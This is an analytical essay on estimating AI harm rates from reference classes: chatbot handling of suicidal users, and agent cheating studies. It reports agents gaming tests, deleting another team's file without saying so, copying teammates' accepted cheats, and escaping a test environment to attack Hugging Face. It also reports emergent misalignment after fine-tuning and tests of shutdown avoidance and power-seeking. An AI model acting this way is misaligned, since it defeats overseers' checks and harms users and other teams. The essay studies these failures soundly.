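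| Share as hard as the tests | Undesired, 2024 | Undesired, 2025 | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (as in the estimate) | 2,400,000 | 4,000,000 | 44% lower |
| 10% | 312,000 | 616,000 | 34% lower |
| 1% | 103,000 | 278,000 | 10% lower |

The totals change far more than the trend, which supports Mengesha and colleagues' view that trends are more robust than levels. But even the trend nearly disappears if hard conversations are rare and ordinary ones didn't improve.

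OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about self-harm and suicide in real conversations fell by 65% as it introduced a new version of GPT-5 and other safeguards. On its automated tests, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 77% for the previous version to 91% for the new one, so failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. The two reductions are close, which suggests that these tests are a reasonable guide to relative change. OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate for real conversations, so the tests can't be checked as a guide to how often the model fails in them.

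OpenAI's 9% failure rate comes from deliberately difficult tests, which a reply can fail for reasons other than not directing the user to professional help. Even clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time. But ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* said OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

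### Long conversations

Short tests may understate the risk, because safeguards that work at first may weaken after many messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the publicised suicides, people had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

Anthropic tested several Claude models in three ways. The first test used single messages that showed a clear risk, and the second used conversations of several turns. In the third, the models continued real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

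| Model | Single messages | Several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The older model looks almost as good as the newer ones on single messages, but over several turns it failed in 44% of scenarios, about three times as often as Opus 4.5.

Longer conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards never weakened, because they give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply. Anthropic also judged the longer conversations on more points, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. The gap between the first two columns therefore doesn't measure how much the safeguards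 weaken. Anthropic ran the tests without the instructions Claude receives in the product, so the results don't measure the product's failure rate either.

OpenAI's results are more encouraging. It estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it chose for their difficulty. It doesn't define reliability for this estimate, so the figure may not be comparable with the 91% on its other tests.

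### Other users and other safeguards

Applying ChatGPT's figures to another chatbot assumes both that the same share of its users is at risk and that it responds to them equally well.

The first is doubtful because different people use different chatbots. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI, but only 3% used Claude. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. If teenagers are at greater risk than adults, ChatGPT's rate would overestimate Claude's even if every adult behaved the same way on both.

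*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to help. Products also differ. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources and continued to do so when testers pushed back. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, later tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT and rated it an unacceptable risk for under-18s (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

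A dispute over one of those tests shows how a safeguard's failure rate can depend on the account. OpenAI promises to alert parents when a teenager's conversation suggests serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, lasting up to an hour, on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. No parent was alerted. If 13 such accounts had been independent trials, this result would rule out an alert rate above about 21% at 95% confidence.

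According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Either way, the result applies to new accounts, so it is a poor estimate for a family that linked its accounts a year ago, but it is still a concern for a teenager whose crisis comes in the first week.

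### Predicting for Character.AI

Character.AI is a companion app on which people talk to invented characters. Mengesha and colleagues say such apps are popular with teenagers and designed to engage users by agreeing with them instead of challenging them. They suggest analysing these apps separately.

The most specific useful class would be Character.AI's own users, divided by age and by the version of the model they talk to. The next best would be users of other companion apps, such as Replika, followed by teenagers on any chatbot. The 0.15% is a rate for ChatGPT users, not for any of these classes. Direct inference doesn't apply as it stands, because Character.AI's users aren't ChatGPT users (except for those who use both). A forecaster has to treat both groups as part of the wider class of chatbot users and hope that ChatGPT's users are typical of it. With a rate for only one chatbot, the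 forecaster can't estimate how much rates vary between chatbots.

Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024. OpenAI's rate is for weekly users. Each monthly user is active in at least one week of the month and at most every week, so Character.AI averaged between about 10 million and 45 million weekly users. If ChatGPT's rate applied to Character.AI, between 16,000 and 68,000 of its weekly users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

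The rate itself could easily be wrong. If the forecaster allows for a threefold error in either direction, which is only a guess, the range widens to between 5,000 and 200,000 people. The app's failure rate is also unknown. If it is between 8% and 60%, the best and worst figures assumed for ChatGPT, between about 400 and 120,000 people a week would get an undesired reply.

The top of that range is about 300 times the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. All three errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together, and if they were independent, the range would shrink to roughly 30-fold. But the errors in the rate and in the replies are probably correlated, since young users would raise the number at risk and agreeable characters would raise the share of bad replies. Giving no estimate seems right, at least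 for any decision that depends on the size of the number.

Running OpenAI's detection system on Character.AI wouldn't fully solve the problem. Much of the conversation on a role-playing app is fiction, and a character can threaten suicide when the user is in no danger. Anthropic's detector for Claude deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide along with real distress. A detector like that might flag conversations at a much higher rate on Character.AI even if no more people were at risk.

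The company could narrow the range quickly. It could count the users in each age group who show signs of risk each week, and have clinicians grade a random sample of the conversations where those signs appear. Grading 400 conversations would give the share of undesired replies to within about five percentage points. A chatbot with tens of millions of users would have enough of these conversations within days, whereas small hospitals struggle to test a sepsis alarm because they have too few cases.

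### Incident reports and lawsuits

Without such data, people often turn to news reports and court cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched two public databases for events that matched their monitoring question. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

Almost all of that increase comes from two entries. One records OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other records an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 matches concern individual people, and three are reports of safety tests. The count rose by four orders of magnitude largely because a company published a statistic, so a company that published nothing would have looked much safer.

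The other database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects news stories automatically and had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case of individual harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. The monitor groups articles published within four days of one another, so a death can be counted again when a lawsuit or a longer feature appears months later.

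For an event to reach either database, somebody must notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. If an event had a 50% chance of passing each of these six steps, one in 64 would be counted. At 60%, about one in 21 would be, so the count would be about three times as high with no difference in harm. Dramatic cases in English with a family willing to speak are the most likely to be counted. A user who gradually becomes more isolated will probably never appear in either database.

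Lawsuits pass through similar filters, and the family also has to find the messages and a lawyer. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, so these cases set a lower bound only on alleged harm.

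The known cases are more useful for showing how harm can happen, and therefore what a company should test for, than for estimating how often it happens. Dividing their number by Character.AI's 45 million users would give a lower bound on the rate, but that bound would be close to zero and wouldn't limit how high the true rate might be. A comparison with ChatGPT wouldn't show which product is more dangerous, because families and journalists may look harder at one than at the other.

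### What the figures mean for one user

The 0.15% is the chance that OpenAI's system would flag a randomly chosen ChatGPT user in a given week. It isn't the chance that ChatGPT will harm the user, or that the user will attempt suicide, since most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

People at risk of self-harm seek out chatbots, so chatbot use and risk will often appear together even if the chatbots do no harm. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, have turned to it for help with their mental health. Suppose that 10% of users are in severe distress (an invented figure), and that half of them use AI for support, compared with 30% of everyone else. Users who turn to AI for support would then be about twice as likely to be in severe distress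 as those who don't (16% versus 7%), even though the example assumes that chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood.

A chatbot could still contribute to a death by encouraging someone to act on a suicidal thought, whatever led that person to it. Talking to one may also make other people feel better. Anthropic found that people tended to express more positive feelings as supportive conversations with Claude went on, but this is weak evidence of how they felt the next day. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who used different chatbots, different versions of one, or none.

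The estimated probability for one person also depends on what the estimator knows about them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly while looking for work, and later that she was depressed. The early signs seemed to have an ordinary explanation, because anxiety and poor sleep are common among people looking for work, and few of those people are suicidal. She had told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, but she had not told her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Anyone who had read those messages would have placed her in a much smaller group at higher risk.

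For the same reason, a low average does not justify discounting what a particular user has written. Once someone describes a plan to end their life, the 99.85% of users who show no such sign are the wrong reference class for that person.

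## Predicting whether an AI agent will cheat from its developer's other models

A business choosing an AI agent can often find test results for a developer's earlier models before anyone has published results for the newest one. A developer probably trains its models in similar ways, so it seems reasonable to expect the new one to behave like the others. This is a direct inference with the developer as the reference class. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results that show how well this inference predicts cheating.

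### What counts as cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 safety tests, including one for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as interfering with how the work is scored, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping a limit that the agent was supposed to observe. In one case, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

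Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

### Does the developer predict the rate?

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Their average, about 35%, is a poor prediction for either model, because it is more than four times Neon's rate and little more than half of Flash's.

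The table shows the method's results for eight models, each predicted from its developer's other models in the table. The last column gives the average for all the other models listed and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%), regardless of developer.

| Model | Actual rate | Predicted from same developer | Predicted from all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.4% |
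| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 13.3% | 12.7% |

The median prediction from the same developer's other models is off by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 4.9 for the general average. Most of the improvement comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For Google's two Gemini 4 models, ignoring the developer would have given better predictions. These eight models are mostly the newest or most extreme of the 20, so the exact errors matter less than how much they differ between developers.

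For Google, a narrower class of models gives better predictions. Faisal reports cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, so predicting one of them from another would be off by a factor of at most 2.4. But successive versions can still differ considerably. Claude Opus 5 cheated 3.4 times as often as Opus 5.5, and its rate lies well outside the later model's confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If a developer has changed its training to discourage cheating, its older models are weaker evidence about the new one, even if their names are similar.

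### Twenty-five scenarios and a working day

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure cheating and did not draw them at random from the work that businesses give to agents, though Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary. Many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut. Suppose that only 2% of a company's tasks offer a shortcut like those in the test, and that its agent never cheats on the rest. Neon would then cheat on 0.16% of tasks and Flash on about 1.3%. Both rates would be a fiftieth of the published ones, though Flash's would still be nearly eight times Neon's.

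Even the ranking of agents may not carry over from a test to a particular deployment. If one agent cheats on 16% of coding tasks and never on office work, and another does the reverse, a test split equally between coding and office work would give both a score of 8%. A software company would see rates of 16% and 0% on its coding tasks. The results for coding environments alone would be a better reference class for that company, though a much smaller one.

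The number of scenarios also limits how well a score predicts behavior in new situations. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If nearly all of its cheating had happened in one scenario, the evidence about a new scenario would be closer to one case of cheating in 25, which gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to about 20%.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, but it is another inference from one class to a different one, and it can't be tested with the tracker's average. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says more generally that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

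The operator's instructions also affect how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. This fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more under the anti-cheating instructions. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of those increases may be chance. For the same reason, the one model that never cheated under ordinary instructions could still have a true cheating rate of up to 12%.

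Knowing only whether a model ever cheats would be even less informative, because the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Developers and outside testers mostly examine one agent at a time, but businesses increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another.

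Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. Its instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

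Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of these agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table shows how much the model's cheating rate changed as Vaid varied its surroundings. The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different sets of problems, so small differences between them mean little.

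| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

A forecaster who used the 7% rate for a team would underestimate cheating by a factor of more than 13 once one cheat had been accepted, even though the model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. An accepted cheat in the shared record is therefore a rebutting defeater for the single-agent rate, because Vaid measured a very different rate in the narrower class of agents that have seen one.

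Seeing one accepted cheat affected some models more than others. It raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.6%. Vaid cites another study in which the developers ranked the other way, with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the developer is no safer as a reference class for teams than for single agents.

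Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On the first programming problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

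The 44% and 2% figures measure influence less cleanly than the experiments that changed only the record, because agents weren't randomly assigned cheating neighbours. The 94% figure isn't a forecast for ordinary work, because cheating was the only way to pass any of the problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Why teams check less

Agents in a team can also do harm without copying anyone, because each leaves the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28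 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and sending everyone else home at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at three points. A model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its gap on the other.

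Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will act. Agents assigned only one module were less likely to test the finished system, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. In a statistical model, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank by 84%, to 4 points.

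This doesn't prove that poor checking caused the gap, since something else might make teams both check less and choose cheaper software. On the news task, checking consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models. But the remedies also suggest that responsibility matters. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent with the authority to fix any part of the system. A business could state in its deployment description whether its team has such a safety lead, because teams with and without one belong to different classes.

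### Many agents, few independent cases

The usual confidence interval is valid only if each agent's behaviour is a separate piece of evidence. If agents copy one another, a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than a few dozen.

Suppose agents work in groups of *m*, and the outcomes of any two agents in a group have correlation ρ. If *v* is the variance of one agent's outcome, the variance of the group's total is

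*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first term is the variance that independent agents would give, and the second comes from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dependence therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ and the width of the confidence interval by the square root of that factor.

Each network had 191 agents whose behaviour Vaid did not fix in advance, for a total of 2,292. Vaid's reported total of 9,167 for this experiment counts each of them once per round. If the correlation within a network were 0.05 (an invented figure), the variance would be 10.5 times what the usual formula gives. The 2,292 agents would provide as much information as about 218 independent ones, and an accurate confidence interval would be more than three times as wide. Larger networks would hardly help, because at that correlation 12 networks can never provide more information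 than 12/0.05 = 240 independent agents. More networks would help, as would more problems, since cheating spread on only one of the two.

A company with 1,000 agents in one shared workspace has the same problem, and a first month without incident there is closer to one observation than to 1,000. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scoring each team's finished software once instead of counting its nine agents separately.

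### When a customer retrains the model

Many businesses fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. The fine-tuned model may keep the base model's name but behave quite differently. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a small, selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

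The 20% depends on which questions they chose, so it isn't a rate for ordinary conversations either. But both models were asked the same questions, and the change was large. Anyone predicting the fine-tuned model's behaviour from the original model's record would have expected almost no such answers. Training on cheating can have similar effects. Faisal describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

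Once a customer fine-tunes a model, the base model's figures are no longer reliable evidence of how the fine-tuned model will behave. Most fine-tuning probably doesn't make a model less safe, and some may make it safer, but the base model's record can't show which has happened. To find out, the customer has to rerun the tests on the fine-tuned model and compare the results with the base model's.

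### What behaviour alone can prove

All of these problems might seem to come from having too few tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer could predict with unlimited records of an agent in one environment. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent takes whichever action its internal model of the world predicts will do best.
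- In the environment where the observer watched it, that model correctly predicts the effects of every action. The researchers call this grounding.
- The observer can measure what the agent is trying to maximise, and the records cover every action.

These assumptions make prediction easier than it is in practice. The observer can work out the agent's best action in the original environment. In a new environment, the observer can rule out an action only if some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the records.

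One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. For these patients, B always works and A works half the time. The AI will now treat only people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. It seems obvious that the AI will choose B.

The observer can't rule out either treatment from the records, because the other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure. The AI may expect A to work for all of them once they take the drug, and B for none. It would then expect A to work for 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 80% of all patients and B for 40%. If it expected the reverse for that 60%, its estimates would be 20% for A and 100% for B. B's advantage in the AI's own estimate could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

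If a share *q* of patients had that blood pressure in the records, with the same success rates among them, B's advantage in the worst case would be

*q* − (0.5*q* + 1 − *q*) = 1.5*q* − 1.

This is positive if *q* is more than two-thirds, in which case the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. An agent's behaviour in one environment limits what it can do in another if the new conditions were already common in the old one.

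Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer who knows only that something about the environment will change, but not how, can't rule out any action by the agent. Knowing what the new population looks like can narrow the possibilities. So can records from several environments in which different things varied, which is a reason to test an agent in many settings instead of repeating the same few. Some questions can't be answered by observing behaviour for any length of time, such as whether an agent's internal model treats its decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

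The third assumption is the problematic one for predicting cheating, because an agent that games a test is pursuing a goal close to the intended one but different from it, such as a passing score. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become wider when the agent's real goal is only correlated with the measured one. If nothing is known about how the two goals are related, the records don't rule anything out.

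These theorems concern certainty, and most forecasts require much less. They treat every internal model that fits the records as possible, but don't estimate how likely each one is. They also concern an agent that always picks its best action, whereas an agent that cheats in 8% of runs evidently doesn't do the same thing every time. A forecaster can still reasonably expect a model that rarely cheated in 25 varied scenarios to cheat rarely in a 26th. The theorems show that this expectation depends on assumptions about how the scenarios resemble one another, and more runs of the same scenarios can't confirm those assumptions.

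### From a count of incidents to a rate

Records of agents at work would avoid many of these assumptions. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents. How alarming that is depends on how many tasks the agents did. Thirty thousand incidents would be a rate of one in 1,000 over 30 million tasks, but one in 100,000 over 3 billion.

Public collections have no such denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly from software developers' forums and similar sites, and classifies 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. Because the 6.0% is a share of complaints, it could rise if agents cheated more or if they caused fewer other problems, such as deleting files. Like reports of harm from chatbots, the collection also depends on who notices a problem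 and posts about it.

To turn their count into a rate, the companies would have to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This could count as one incident, 1,200 (one per agent) or 70,000 (one per message). It is one incident for estimating how often such episodes begin, but 1,200 for estimating how many agents took part, though the agents are far from independent.

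The companies would also have to correct for errors in detection:

rate = flagged incidents × share that are genuine ÷ (share of genuine incidents flagged × tasks monitored).

If 60% of 30,000 flagged incidents were genuine and the monitor caught half of all genuine incidents, the true number would be 36,000. People can estimate the share of flagged incidents that are genuine by checking them. Estimating the share of genuine incidents that the monitor caught is harder, because it requires reading a random sample of the tasks the monitor didn't flag. Vaid did this on a small scale, with separate AI models reading every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. For rare incidents, the sample would have to be very large or weighted towards the tasks where a missed case is most likely.

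A single rate for each company would have the same problem as the average of Neon and Flash, so a business would need separate figures for each model version, for agents working alone and in teams, and for different kinds of task. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check. A table of incidents and monitored tasks, with definitions and error rates, would be a claim of this kind.

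## Failures too rare to have appeared in tests

Even a complete record of incidents leaves out failures that haven't happened yet. Williams and colleagues, who forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from simulated conversations, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss it, but a popular chatbot will produce it repeatedly.

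### The arithmetic of scale

If each conversation fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the expected number of failures is *np*. The table uses Williams and colleagues' rate of one in 10 million.

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
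| 1 billion | 100 | practically certain |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach a billion in ten days. Simulating 1 million conversations without a failure offers little assurance at that scale, since by the 3/*n* rule there could still be up to 3,000 failures in the billion.

An expected count of one failure does not guarantee a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It will average one failure a day, but about 37% of days will have none.

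Multiplying a failure rate by a huge number of uses also magnifies any doubt about what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses and another failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the ratio between their failure rates depended on whether the definition included gibberish, failures to refuse, or both.

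### When failures share a cause

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, meaning a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The failure rate can differ between conversations. If it changes from week to week, as GPT-5.4's did, using the average rate gives almost the same answer.

Uncertainty about a shared flaw matters much more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fail in one conversation in 100,000, and that it never fails without the flaw. The average failure rate is still one in 10 million, so the expected number of failures in a billion conversations is 100. But there is now a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000.

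Testing is also more useful in this case. If the flaw exists, a million simulated conversations should reveal it about ten times, so seeing no failures would be excellent evidence that the model doesn't have it. A developer who knows only the average rate can't tell which case applies.

### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how likely it was to fail. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in answer to it. If a model gives a harmful answer twice when asked the same question 1,000 times, the elicitation probability is about 0.2%. Most tests ask only once, so they would probably record a pass.

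The danger in a deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful behavior. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as a deployment receives more queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests why. Averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution whatever the data look like. Maxima of large samples similarly tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs follow the type called Gumbel, after converting each probability *p* into a score:

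ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

With a Gumbel-type tail, each fixed step up in score divides the share of queries above it by the same factor. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

The score that one query in *n* exceeds is ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, found by setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for ψ. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

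The table shows a made-up example. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores range roughly from the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. The last three rows come from the line.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −3.03 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
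| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The score rises by about 0.4 at every step. Nobody running the test would have seen a failure, but a deployment of a million queries should include one query that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

A failure can be likely over many queries even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance, by combining the probabilities of all the queries.

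### How accurate were the forecasts?

The first experiments concerned misuse. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely several Claude models were to answer. They usually did this by calculating the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model but misses every other wording of the same information.

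The second set concerned misaligned actions. The researchers gave 100,000 system prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigning it jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. It then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere.

A simpler baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in a test, so ordinary queries determined its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in the misuse experiments, as the factor by which forecasts were too high or too low.

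| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |

The line did better each time, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. Its forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the average to reach 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%.

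Errors that large matter less than they seem to, because many of the true probabilities were tiny, some below one in 10³⁰. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. For misaligned actions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The forecast's advantage was smaller on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the baseline.

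The longest forecasts went from 100 test queries to deployments about a thousand times as large. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean forecasting for a deployment a million times as large. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, since the forecast only continues the same line, but nobody has checked.

### Later tests and improvements

Forecasts did less well on real users' messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured how likely eleven open models were to begin a reply with an offensive word when given 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat. For every model, the forecast of the highest such probability was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Larger models were no more predictable than small ones.

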